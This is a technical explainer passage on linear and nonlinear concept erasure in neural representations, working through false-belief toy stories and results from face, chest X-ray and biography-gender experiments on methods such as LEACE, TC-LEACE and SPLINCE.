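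Blocking every possible probe requires the whole distribution of representations to be the same in each class, a condition *MUtE* states explicitly. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to approach this condition by minimising a measure of distance between the class distributions that is zero only when they are identical. They describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

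### When equal averages are enough

Linear erasure is complete when the representations in each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution and the classes have different means but share one covariance matrix, S. The class distributions then have the same shape and differ only in location.

A linear edit x′ = Px + c turns each class's Gaussian into another Gaussian, with mean Pμᵢ + c and covariance PSPᵀ. The classes share the covariance S before the edit, so they share PSPᵀ after it, and linear guardedness makes their means equal too. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely. The edited classes therefore have identical distributions, and no probe, however powerful, can tell them apart.

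We can also see this from the best possible probe before erasure. It compares how likely x is under each class, and for two Gaussians with a shared covariance the logarithm of that ratio is

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹x + constant

The quadratic terms cancel because S is the same in both classes. All the information about the concept is therefore in one linear score, so a nonlinear probe can't predict the concept better than the best linear probe.

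The argument holds whenever one cloud is a shifted copy of the other, even if the clouds aren't Gaussian. If every representation is a class average plus variation that is independent of the class, any linear edit that equalises the averages makes the two classes' distributions identical. This is why LEACE and R-LACE happened to erase b completely in the earlier toy example, where x was (r, r + b) and b was independent of r. Changing Sally's belief from "basket" to "box" moved every point by (0, 2), wherever the marble was.

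When the label is f, the balanced stories violate the condition as much as possible. The covariance of b and r has to be the same in both classes, but it is +1 when beliefs are true and −1 when they are false.

A popular way of steering language models, adding the difference between two class averages to the activations, also implicitly relies on this condition. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) shows that for Gaussians with equal covariances, this shift is the way to move one class onto the other that changes the activations least. When the covariances differ, the map must also stretch or rotate the activations. Singh and colleagues derive such a map, which matches both means and covariances. But it edits only the examples in one class, so, like Oracle LEACE, it needs each example's label.

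For b in a real network, the exception would require "Sally thinks it's in the box" to shift the representation by the same amount in every story, regardless of where the marble is, how the story is worded and how many other people are in it. That seems unlikely to hold exactly, though it could hold roughly. Comparing the class covariances after the edit checks part of this condition and takes little computation. If the covariances clearly differ, a quadratic probe can use the difference to help predict b.

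### What a later linear classifier can leak

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested whether the remaining concept information matters when only a linear classifier uses the edited representation. A *log-linear* model computes one linear score per label and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, so the highest score gets the highest probability. Earlier work had assumed that if a log-linear model can't predict a concept from the representation, the predictions of a log-linear model trained for another task can't reveal it either.

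The assumption is false when the other task has more than two labels. The paper's counterexample has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, and the concept's value alternates from one quadrant to the next. The balanced marble stories have this arrangement when the concept is f. A classifier trained to distinguish the four kinds of story has the linear scores b + r, −b + r, −b − r and b − r. In every story, the score for the correct kind is 2 and the others are 0 or −2, so the classifier is always right.

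Anyone who sees the second classifier's answer can then tell whether Sally is mistaken by grouping "box, box" with "basket, basket" and the other two answers together. The scores carry no linear information about f because they are linear functions of a guarded representation, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step that can make the concept recoverable. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves that this works whenever a set of linear boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, as long as the classifier has enough labels. With large enough weights, its predictions reveal nearly all the information about the concept.

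The trick fails when the classifier has only two labels. A binary classifier outputs "yes" if a linear score is above a threshold and "no" otherwise. Someone who sees only this output can guess one value of the concept for "yes" and the other for "no", do the reverse, or ignore the output. Each of these strategies is a single linear cut-off on the representation, so if no linear cut-off predicts the concept, the classifier's output can't reveal it. With four labels, a guess can combine regions on opposite sides of the plane, which no single cut-off can do.

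The binary result assumes a condition that LEACE doesn't necessarily meet. The proof covers models whose output takes only two values, one on each side of a cut-off, so it assumes that the concept is guarded against cut-offs. Equal class means don't guarantee this. In the lopsided example, the binary rule "below −0.5" reveals the concept with 95% balanced accuracy. In the balanced stories, a binary classifier could answer whether the marble is in the box and Sally believes it is there. Every "yes" would mean that her belief is true, and two-thirds of the "no" answers would come from stories where it is false.

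The bound can also be stated in terms of accuracy. If the two values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the concept with accuracy more than ε above chance, then the share of "yes" answers from any binary linear classifier can differ between the two groups by at most 2ε. (The paper adds the differences for "yes" and "no", which gives 4ε.) For example, if the best linear probe is right 51% of the time, the share of "yes" answers can differ by at most two percentage points. The bound holds even if the concept is strongly correlated with the task.

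Experiments on gender in short biographies fit the theory reasonably well. After erasure with R-LACE, binary classifiers trained to tell pairs of professions apart leaked little information about gender. Classifiers whose labels the researchers optimised to reveal gender recovered nearly all of that information with four to eight labels. This shows how much a multiclass classifier can leak, but an ordinary classifier with the same number of labels might leak much less.

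The multiclass case is the relevant one for language models because their last step is a softmax over the whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of word pieces. If an edit is made just before this step, only a linear layer and the softmax follow it, but these two can still make the choice of words depend on a linearly guarded concept.

### What perfect erasure has to give up

Information theory gives limits that apply to every edit, linear or not. The *entropy* H(x) measures in bits how uncertain someone is about the original representation x before seeing it, and H(x | z) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the concept z. The mutual information I(x′; x) is the number of bits of information about x that the edited representation x′ retains.

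*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if x′ carries no information about z, then

I(x′; x) ≤ H(x | z)

Because the edit depends only on x, the information x′ carries about x is the sum of what it carries about the concept z and what it carries about x once z is known. The second part can't exceed H(x | z). Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, so it can keep at most H(x | z) bits about x. An edit that keeps u bits about x must therefore leak at least u − H(x | z) bits about z.

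In the balanced stories, the pair (b, r) carries two bits, and one bit remains uncertain once f is known, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one bit. If it reaches this limit without using randomness, it must send the two true-belief stories to two different outputs, and the two false-belief stories to the same two outputs. There are only two ways to do this. Pairing stories with the same r keeps r and deletes b, while pairing stories with the same b keeps b and deletes r. An eraser that hides f perfectly, keeps one full bit and preserves the marble's location must therefore delete the belief.

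The limit can be more severe for b, Sally's belief about the marble's location. In the unbalanced stories, the marble's actual location, r, carries 0.81 bits and is a good predictor of b. If b must be perfectly unreadable, at most 0.60 bits can remain, so some information about r must be lost.

Whether an edit can reach the bound depends on the data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes a finite set of possible representations, each of which occurs in only one class. If the classes have the same list of probabilities, in any order, an edit can reach the bound exactly by matching points of equal probability across classes. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but it needs a partly random edit that keeps less information than the bound allows, and nobody has a general formula for the best one. Matching also requires knowing the probability distribution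 of the representations, which is hard to estimate from few samples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reach the same bound by a different argument. They assume that two independent factors, the concept and everything else, determine each representation. They train an encoder to produce x′, and a decoder to reconstruct x from x′ and the concept label. If the reconstruction is perfect and x′ is independent of the concept, then x′ contains everything except the concept. The proof applies to encoders that satisfy both conditions, and the researchers state that training may not find one.

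Simai and colleagues assume that the concept is independent of the other information to be preserved, and they call this assumption idealised. If the two are correlated, some of the other information reveals the concept, so perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible. This may matter little when the correlation is weak, since small departures from independence caused only small losses in their simulations. But when the concept is what someone believes, its correlation with the facts usually won't be weak, because people mostly believe what is true.

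*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in image generators. It studies methods that retrain a model to stop producing a given concept, and proves that none can remove the concept perfectly without affecting an entangled neighbouring concept. The minimum damage grows in proportion to how entangled the two are. Results for thirteen existing methods were consistent with the predicted boundary. This suggests that the conflict doesn't come from any particular erasure technique, though it isn't evidence about probes or activations.

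Even perfect erasure protects only against someone who sees x′ and nothing else. He and colleagues also give an exclusive-or example of this. In the balanced stories, a representation that held only f would be completely independent of b, but anyone who also knew r could work out b. This is a case of conditional leakage.

### The intractability conjecture

These limits leave open whether anyone could find a good nonlinear eraser in practice. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is computationally intractable to stop every nonlinear probe from reading the concept without destroying other information in the representations, unless one knows in detail the process that generated the data.

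They reason that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, since one has to find the information before removing it selectively. In the worst case, x could contain z in encrypted form. Decoding z would then be infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and removing it while keeping everything else would presumably be infeasible too.

In the product example, the search grows quickly with the number of coordinates multiplied. If a concept is the product of two coordinates out of 1,000, there are about 500,000 pairs to check, which is easy. With ten coordinates, there are more than 10²³ combinations. Faster methods exist when the labels have no noise, but nobody knows an efficient one for labels with even a little noise.

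An outside attacker with no special knowledge can't read encrypted information, but later layers of the same network might be able to decode it. Training could in principle have shaped those layers to decode whatever the earlier layers encode, so encrypting the information may not make it harmless.

The newer results neither prove nor refute the conjecture. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* constructs perfect erasers, but it assumes the distribution is known, which is close to the exception that Belrose and colleagues allow. Simai and colleagues prove what a successful encoder would achieve, but not that one can be found efficiently. The conjecture is also about the worst case, and ordinary training probably doesn't produce anything like encryption. The false-belief label can survive a linear eraser without encryption, because the network only has to store b and r separately.

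Belrose and colleagues suggest that if a known algorithm generates the data, it may be possible to remove a concept efficiently by cutting the causal links between the concept and the representation. This exception could matter for experiments, because a researcher who writes marble stories from a template knows exactly how b and r enter the text and can vary them at will. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how people's beliefs enter the ordinary text that language models are trained on.

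## Why a belief is hard to erase while the facts it tracks are kept

People are usually right about where things are, so b and r are correlated in most collections of stories. A linear eraser applied to b therefore also removes part of r, and it can still leave b fully recoverable.

### Erasing b when Sally is usually right

Suppose again that x = (b, r), with +1 for the box and −1 for the basket. The marble is in each location in half the stories, and for each location, Sally is right in 80% of the stories. The covariance of b and r is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The stories in which Sally thinks "box" average (1, 0.6), and those in which she thinks "basket" average (−1, −0.6), so LEACE has to remove the direction (1, 0.6).

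The best linear measurement of b is the first coordinate, which is b itself. LEACE therefore subtracts b times (1, 0.6):

x′ = (b, r) − b · (1, 0.6) = (0, r − 0.6b)

| Sally thinks | Marble is in | Share of stories | r − 0.6b |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | box | 40% | 0.4 |
| basket | basket | 40% | −0.4 |
| basket | box | 10% | 1.6 |
| box | basket | 10% | −1.6 |

The remaining number averages zero whatever Sally thinks, so it linearly guards b. But it takes a different value for each combination of b and r, so the edit has lost no information. The sign gives r, and guessing that Sally's belief matches r is correct 80% of the time. The size is 0.4 when she is right and 1.6 when she is wrong, so it gives f exactly, and together with the sign it gives b.

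The edit does make r harder to read in the ordinary cases, where Sally is right. Before the edit, box stories and basket stories were 2 apart on the second coordinate. Afterwards they are only 0.8 apart when Sally is right in both. When she is wrong in both, the gap grows to 3.2, which makes r easier to read. If Sally were right 95% of the time, LEACE would leave r − 0.9b, and the gap between the ordinary cases would shrink to 0.2.

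### Imputation and conditional leakage

Some ability to guess b is unavoidable if the representation keeps r. In what He and colleagues call *imputation*, someone who knows the permitted fact uses its correlation with the concept to guess the concept, without looking at the representation. *Conditional leakage* is what the representation reveals beyond that, among cases that share the same value of the permitted fact. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows why imputation is the least one can ask for. When the task labels are inherently uncertain, any representation that is useful for a task must also leak information about other attributes.

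The amount of imputation depends on β. In the marble stories, β is the share of cases where the marble is in the box when Sally thinks it is there, minus the share when she thinks it is in the basket. These shares are 80% and 20%, so β = 0.6. The highest possible AUROC for predicting b from r alone is 0.5 + |β|/2, which is 0.8 here. He et al. call this the imputation ceiling. A probe that scores above it must be using conditional leakage, but a score below it doesn't show whether the probe uses such leakage.

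The comparison can mislead badly on the LEACE-edited stories. Take −(r − 0.6b) as a score for "Sally thinks box". When the marble is in the box, the score is −0.4 if she thinks "box" and −1.6 if she thinks "basket". When the marble is in the basket, it is 1.6 if she thinks "box" and 0.4 if she thinks "basket". Within each group, the score ranks every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Over all the stories, its AUROC is 0.36, or 0.64 with the sign reversed, both well under the ceiling. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figure for this score would pass an edit that leaves b fully recoverable by anyone who knows where the marble is.

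### The incompatibility theorem

He and colleagues prove that this is not specific to LEACE. Ordinary linear guardedness is *global*: it requires equal class averages over the whole population. *Task-conditional* linear guardedness requires equal class averages within each group, or stratum, of cases with the same task label. If the task and the concept are associated (β ≠ 0), no representation can satisfy both conditions and still carry a linear signal about the task.

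Let s be any linear score computed from the edited representation, and suppose task-conditional guardedness holds. Then the average of s is some number g₁ when the marble is in the box and g₀ when it is in the basket, regardless of where Sally thinks it is.

1. Let π₁ be the share of stories with the marble in the box among those where Sally thinks "box". The average of s in those stories is π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀.
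2. Let π₀ be the same share among the stories where she thinks "basket". The average of s there is π₀g₁ + (1 − π₀)g₀.
3. The two averages differ by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀), which is β(g₁ − g₀).
4. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ = g₀, so no linear score has a different average when the marble moves. ∎

A score that tracks only whether the marble is in the box will be higher, on average, for people who think "box", because they are usually right. Global guardedness rules out that difference, so a linear score for r can survive only if it compensates by depending on b among stories with the same r, as r − 0.6b does.

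A more powerful eraser doesn't get around this. He and colleagues also prove a version for complete erasure. If the edited representation is statistically independent of b but still contains any information about r, someone who knows r can learn something about b from it. Research on fair classification had already found the same conflict between two definitions of fairness. The conflict disappears when b and r are not associated, but even then LEACE can leave information about b that can be recovered by someone who knows r. This happens if b moves the representation one way in box stories and another way in basket stories, because LEACE removes only one direction.

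### Erasing within groups

Since only one of the two conditions can hold in a useful representation, He and colleagues choose the conditional one. Their method, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), works like LEACE but computes the covariance between the representation and the concept separately within each stratum of the task, so it removes different directions. With two strata, there are at most two directions to project out. Fitting requires labels for both the task and the concept, but applying the edit requires neither.

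In the marble stories, the direction (1, 0.6) that LEACE removed is the sum of (0.64, 0) and (0.36, 0.6). The vector (0.64, 0) is how b varies with the representation among stories with the same r. The vector (0.36, 0.6) comes entirely from the correlation between b and r. TC-LEACE removes only the direction (1, 0) and leaves (0.6r, r). The marble's location is intact, and the best way to guess b from what remains is to assume that Sally is right. However, an ordinary linear probe now reaches 80% accuracy on b, so TC-LEACE would fail the common check that a probe is at chance, even though it is the better edit.

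Someone who writes the stories can get nearly the same result by fitting ordinary LEACE for b on the balanced stories. Balancing removes the correlation between b and r, so LEACE deletes only the first coordinate. Applying the same edit to stories in which Sally is usually right then leaves (0, r). This approach still requires the fitted edit to work on stories with a different mix of true and false beliefs.

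### What happened with faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings". They used 85 pairs of labels, keeping one label in each pair as the task and erasing the other as the concept, with |β| ranging from 0 to 0.68. They took representations from four general-purpose vision models. No person appeared in both the training and the test photographs, and the data used to fit the eraser was kept separate from the data used for the attackers (probes trained to recover the concept).

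After LEACE, linear attackers reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. Attackers that used a small neural network and the task label reached 0.86 to 0.90 within strata. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the conditional leakage in place.

Most of that leakage was nonlinear and appeared even when the two labels were almost unrelated, so it isn't evidence for the theorem. The linear attackers are a better test. With CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker given the task label reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of pairs. The effect is modest but grows with β, as predicted.

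The second dataset, 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, has a much stronger association. The task is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77. The main results come from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

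| AUROC on new patients | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker sees only the representation | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

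After LEACE, an attacker could still tell quite well which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. An auditor who compared the score of 0.804 after LEACE with the imputation ceiling of 0.886 would miss this and conclude that the images revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. The auditor would also rank TC-LEACE as the leakier method, although the two leaked about equally among patients with the same diagnosis.

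LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax probe's AUROC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of this loss. As the marble example would suggest, after LEACE the linear probe was worse at detecting treated cases of pneumothorax than untreated ones, because removing information about the tube also removed some information about the disease. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a nonlinear form.

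He and colleagues derive a formula for this loss. If a linear score separates the two task classes by Δ standard deviations within each concept group, global guardedness reduces the separation to (1 − β)Δ for pairs that follow the association and increases it to (1 + β)Δ for pairs that go against it. In the marble example, Δ is 2 and β is 0.6, which gives the gaps of 0.8 and 3.2. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the overall AUROC for the marble's location would fall from 0.92 to 0.79. On CelebA, the full version of the formula predicted this part of the loss with an average error below 0.003 for every model.

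The evidence that TC-LEACE helps is weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. Over all 85 CelebA pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it appeared only among the strongly associated pairs. The X-ray result depends on one pair of labels, and only 34 images in each test set showed a tube without a pneumothorax. Part of the linear leakage there came from fitting the eraser on too few patients. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images to be released, a linear attacker reached 0.56 and 0.53 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.50 and 0.48 after TC-LEACE. The theorem explains only this remaining difference.

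They also tried a method that, like Oracle LEACE, uses each image's true tube label to shift images with and without a tube to the same average. Within diagnosis groups, a neural attacker's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 after the edit. The shift includes the part of the difference that is due to the disease, so among patients with the same diagnosis, it moves those with a tube too far and makes them easier to identify.

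### Keeping the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, looks like a more direct solution. It adds a second requirement to LEACE, that the covariance between the representation and the task label must stay exactly the same. Of the linear edits that satisfy both requirements, SPLINCE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the representation. Such an edit exists unless the task and the concept covary with the representation in the same direction.

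In the marble stories, SPLINCE has to send (1, 0.6) to zero and leave (0.6, 1), the covariance of x with r, unchanged. The only matrix that does so gives

x′ = (0.6, 1) · (r − 0.6b) / 0.64

This is the same number that LEACE left, multiplied by a constant and placed along a different line. The average gap between box stories and basket stories is back to 2 on the second coordinate, but f can still be read from the size and b from the whole. More generally, He and colleagues point out that SPLINCE keeps the task signal and global guardedness by design, so by the theorem it must leave conditional leakage. In their X-ray tests, retrained linear probes and attackers scored within 0.009 of what they scored with LEACE.

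SPLINCE can still be useful when nothing downstream is retrained. The paper that introduced it describes editing the last layer of Llama language models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. Both methods reduced the multiplier for stereotypes from 3.6 to between 0.8 and 0.9. SPLINCE therefore preserved the factual signal, but in this model it also made that signal stronger than it was before erasure. The paper also reports that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, where one would probably want to edit a belief.

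### Belief can be computed from what people could see

None of these experiments involved beliefs, so extending their results to beliefs is an inference. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are correlated, but neither determines the other. In stories like Sally's, a few physical facts completely determine the belief, so it should be harder to erase the belief while keeping those facts.

Sally believes the marble is where she last saw it, because her belief changes only when she sees the marble move. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* expresses this rule in dynamic epistemic logic, a system for calculating how events change what people believe. Bolander's first attempt built Sally's ignorance into the description of Anne's action, so it gave Sally a false belief even in a story where she never leaves the room. The corrected version records who can currently see whom as a fact about the scene, alongside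 the marble's location. A general rule then updates everyone's beliefs after each action, and it gives the right answer for Sally.

This matters for a behaviorist genie, since an AI that handles physical objects around people needs information about where the people are, which doors are closed and when somebody left. If the network keeps those facts, erasing b removes only the result of a calculation whose inputs all remain. In the terms of He and colleagues, the imputation ceiling for b is then 1.

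Work on language models suggests that much of the difficulty in answering questions about beliefs lies in tracking the facts those beliefs depend on. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each story into a formal list of events. An ordinary program then tracked facts such as where things were and what each person had seen and heard. With this record, the accuracy of GPT-4o (a 2024 model) on belief questions rose from 58% to 89% on one benchmark and from 85% to 91% on another. The model still had to infer the belief from the record, and it did so incorrectly from a correct record in 27 of 40 remaining errors that the researchers checked by hand.

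That last step was once an obstacle. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, found that eight models were fairly good at identifying who had perceived each event but did poorly on false-belief questions, even when the prompt listed the right perceivers. The models did much better when simple text matching deleted every sentence about events the character hadn't perceived, and they answered from the rest. So a network might keep the facts about perception without being able to use them, but the missing operation is only a filter, and newer models often pass short tests of this kind.

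There is also direct evidence that some networks store visibility separately and use it later. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories with sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". When they replaced the activations at a sentence denying visibility with those from a sentence asserting it, the model's answer about the character's belief changed from "unknown" to what the character would have seen. The replacement worked in layers 10 to 23 at the visibility sentence, and after layer 31 at the words of the question and answer. An eraser aimed at the belief might remove little at the visibility sentence, where the model apparently holds only a marker of who sees whom. Whether later layers rebuild an erased belief is a separate question that only interventions on running networks can answer.

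Erasing perceptual access as well runs into the same problem, because what Sally can see follows from where she is standing and where the walls are. The argument is weaker for beliefs that don't come from watching things happen. What a programmer thinks about an AI's goals depends on which logs they read, what colleagues told them and what they assumed beforehand. Records of who opened which file are physical facts too, but inferring a belief from them takes much more guesswork than applying the marble rule, so erasure might do some good there.

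### What an audit should hold fixed

He and colleagues recommend that auditors use nonlinear attackers, report each stratum separately and state the imputation ceiling. For a belief, the auditor also has to choose the strata, and the result depends largely on that choice.

| Held fixed within each stratum | Why b still varies | What leakage within strata would show |
|---|---|---|
| The marble's final location | Sally may have missed a move | The representation distinguishes mistaken people from informed ones |
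| Every move of the marble | Sally's view of the moves differs | The representation contains what Sally saw, or the belief itself |
| Every move, and everything Sally could see | It doesn't vary | Nothing, because no comparison is possible |

The audit should at least hold the final location fixed. With two hiding places, b and f carry the same information among stories with the same final location, so the audit also tests whether false beliefs are detectable. But a high score could come from irrelevant differences between the plots, such as an extra sentence about Anne moving the marble.

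Holding every move fixed is cleaner, but it requires matched stories. *CARD* (2026), a study of vision-language models, builds such pairs in a grid world where levers control gates. The two stories in a pair have the same events and paths, and differ only in whether the lever is close enough to its gate for the character to see it. A program checks that the rest of the scene is identical. An attacker who can tell the two stories apart after an erasure must be using the character's view or something derived from it. A marble version would need plenty of both kinds of story in every stratum to avoid the shortage that limited the X-ray study.

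The last row of the table applies to an AI with complete information about the physical scene. If its builders allow it to encode every move and every line of sight, they have also allowed it to encode b, so no audit of the representation could count the belief as a leak.

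## What probes recover after gender and other attributes are erased

Most experiments that measure how much of a concept remains after a linear edit concern gender. In these experiments, researchers take representations from a frozen network (one they no longer train), fit an eraser, and train a new probe on the edited representations. They then compare the probe's accuracy on unseen examples with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

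### Gender in word vectors

The earliest of this work used word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that each represent a word in every context. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, subtracted the vectors of paired words, such as "he" and "she", to find the main directions in which the pairs differed. They set the components along these directions to zero for words that ought to be neutral, and moved those words so that each was equally far from the male and female words.

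Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that such methods mostly hid the gender information. Deleting a few directions out of hundreds barely changes the distances between words, so words with a female association stayed close together. A word's neighbours therefore revealed its old association, even if its component along the gender direction was zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these tests when they introduced INLP. They used GloVe word vectors and selected the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

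People are not very good at choosing by hand which directions to remove. Ten rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions based on obvious pairs, such as "mother" and "father", reduced it only to 80.7%.

Other checks gave mixed results. Clustering without gender labels split the words exactly into male and female groups before the edit, but produced groups that had almost nothing to do with gender afterwards. Similarities between the vectors also matched human judgements of word similarity better after the edit, so it did no obvious harm. But words' nearest neighbours still reflected gender bias. For a list of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues compared each word's original gender bias with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that had leaned towards one gender before the edit. The correlation fell only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.734.

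Some of that correlation is a form of imputation. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may still look male only because it lies near other scientific words that used to have a male bias. An eraser could prevent this only by also removing the information that chemistry is a science.

The gender labels in this experiment are unusual because the researchers calculated them from the vectors themselves, by measuring each word along the direction from "she" to "he", so a linear classifier was certain to do well before the edit. A belief label, by contrast, would come from the plot of a story, and a network might not store it along one direction.

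### Biographies, professions and gender

Much of the later evidence comes from the short web biographies collected for *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). Each biography is labeled with the person's gender, male or female, and one of 28 professions. The version that Ravfogel and colleagues used contains 393,423 biographies, a quarter of them for testing. Always guessing the most common label is right 53.5% of the time for gender and about a third of the time for profession.

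Some of the professions have far more women than others, so gender is a useful clue to a person's profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the *true-positive-rate gap* to measure how this affects a classifier. If a classifier recognises 90% of the male surgeons and 80% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. To get one number for all 28 professions, researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root.

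The gap correlates strongly with the share of women in each profession, which suggests that classifiers rely on gender. Deleting names and pronouns from the texts only partly reduces this correlation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it was still 0.71 after the deletion for a classifier based on word vectors. With INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425 while leaving names and pronouns in the texts.

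In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues represented each biography by a single vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer. After erasure with LEACE, a logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close with an edit of similar size, but INLP did not.

They also tested a logistic regression that predicts professions. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but these figures seem to come from a classifier trained on the original vectors and applied to the edited ones. When they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158.

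### What the refitted classifier shows

Refitting undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though the edit had made gender linearly unpredictable. This can happen because LEACE equalises the average vectors of all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. Profession and gender are correlated, so by the incompatibility theorem of He and colleagues, edited vectors that still carry a linear signal about who is a nurse must also differ linearly between men and women with the same nurse label. Refitting can tune the classifier's weights to such differences wherever they help to predict professions. The old weights were fitted before the edit, so they were not tuned to these differences.

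The number of professions may also matter, because a classifier that chooses among 28 labels can leak a linearly guarded concept.

The published figures do not distinguish between these two explanations or show the direction of the gaps after refitting. In the marble stories, global erasure made r harder to read when Sally was right and easier to read when she was wrong. A similar effect here would make male nurses easier to recognise than female ones, but squaring the gaps would hide this reversal.

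The INLP experiments provide a partial comparison. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, so INLP also removed gender differences within professions. After they retrained the final classifier, the gap with BERT fell from 0.184 to 0.095, compared with 0.158 after LEACE and refitting. We would expect this if differences within professions cause much of the gap. However, INLP ran for 300 rounds and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, so general damage to the vectors may also have contributed.

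The 0.084 figure is therefore relevant when someone edits a finished system without training it further. If a later layer can adapt to the edit, 0.158 is more relevant.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested what happens as the task and the concept become more strongly associated. They used tweets labeled for happy or sad sentiment and for "race", which in practice meant whether the tweet was in African American English or Standard American English. When sentiment and dialect were unrelated, removing dialect with INLP reduced sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it reduced sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67%. In that second case, sentiment and dialect were as strongly associated as b and r are when Sally is right in 80% of stories.

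Part of that loss came from removing dialect as a shortcut, since dialect alone would have predicted the sentiment of these tweets with 80% accuracy. But 67% is well below the 76% that the classifier reached when dialect did not predict sentiment, so the edit seems to have removed information about sentiment as well.

### Neural networks after LEACE

Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how well a small neural network could recover gender after LEACE, as a baseline for their own nonlinear method. From BERT's representations of the biographies, the network predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before LEACE and 98.6% after it. LEACE removed only one of the 768 dimensions.

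The results were similar for GloVe word vectors and tweets. After erasure, probe accuracy at telling male from female words in GloVe fell from 100% to 96.3%. When neutral words formed a third class, it fell from 100% to 81.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy at identifying the dialect of tweets fell from 88.0% to 84.5%. Erasure had very little effect on information it did not target, with profession accuracy falling by 0.2 points and sentiment accuracy by 0.1.

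LEACE did make gender harder for probes to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger reported that the minimum description length for gender in the biographies, which reflects how much effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy, rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. But with enough training examples, the extra effort made little difference to the final accuracy.

A neural network scored 96.3% on word vectors after LEACE and 85.0% after INLP. LEACE had removed only two dimensions, while INLP had removed dozens. The extra dimensions that INLP removed probably carried some of the information that a nonlinear probe can use, although the two experiments used different probes and test words.

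These measurements also apply to R-LACE when it removes one dimension for a two-valued concept. R-LACE's exact solution deletes the same direction as LEACE. As in the toy example, a linear map converts either edited version into the other, so a sufficiently flexible probe should do equally well on both. R-LACE's gradient search only approximates the exact solution, so small differences are possible.

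Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used a stricter test in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They trained ten probes on each set of edited representations and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers that differed only in their random starting weights. The other seven were support vector machines (SVMs), which classify a point by its similarity to labelled examples, and each had different settings.

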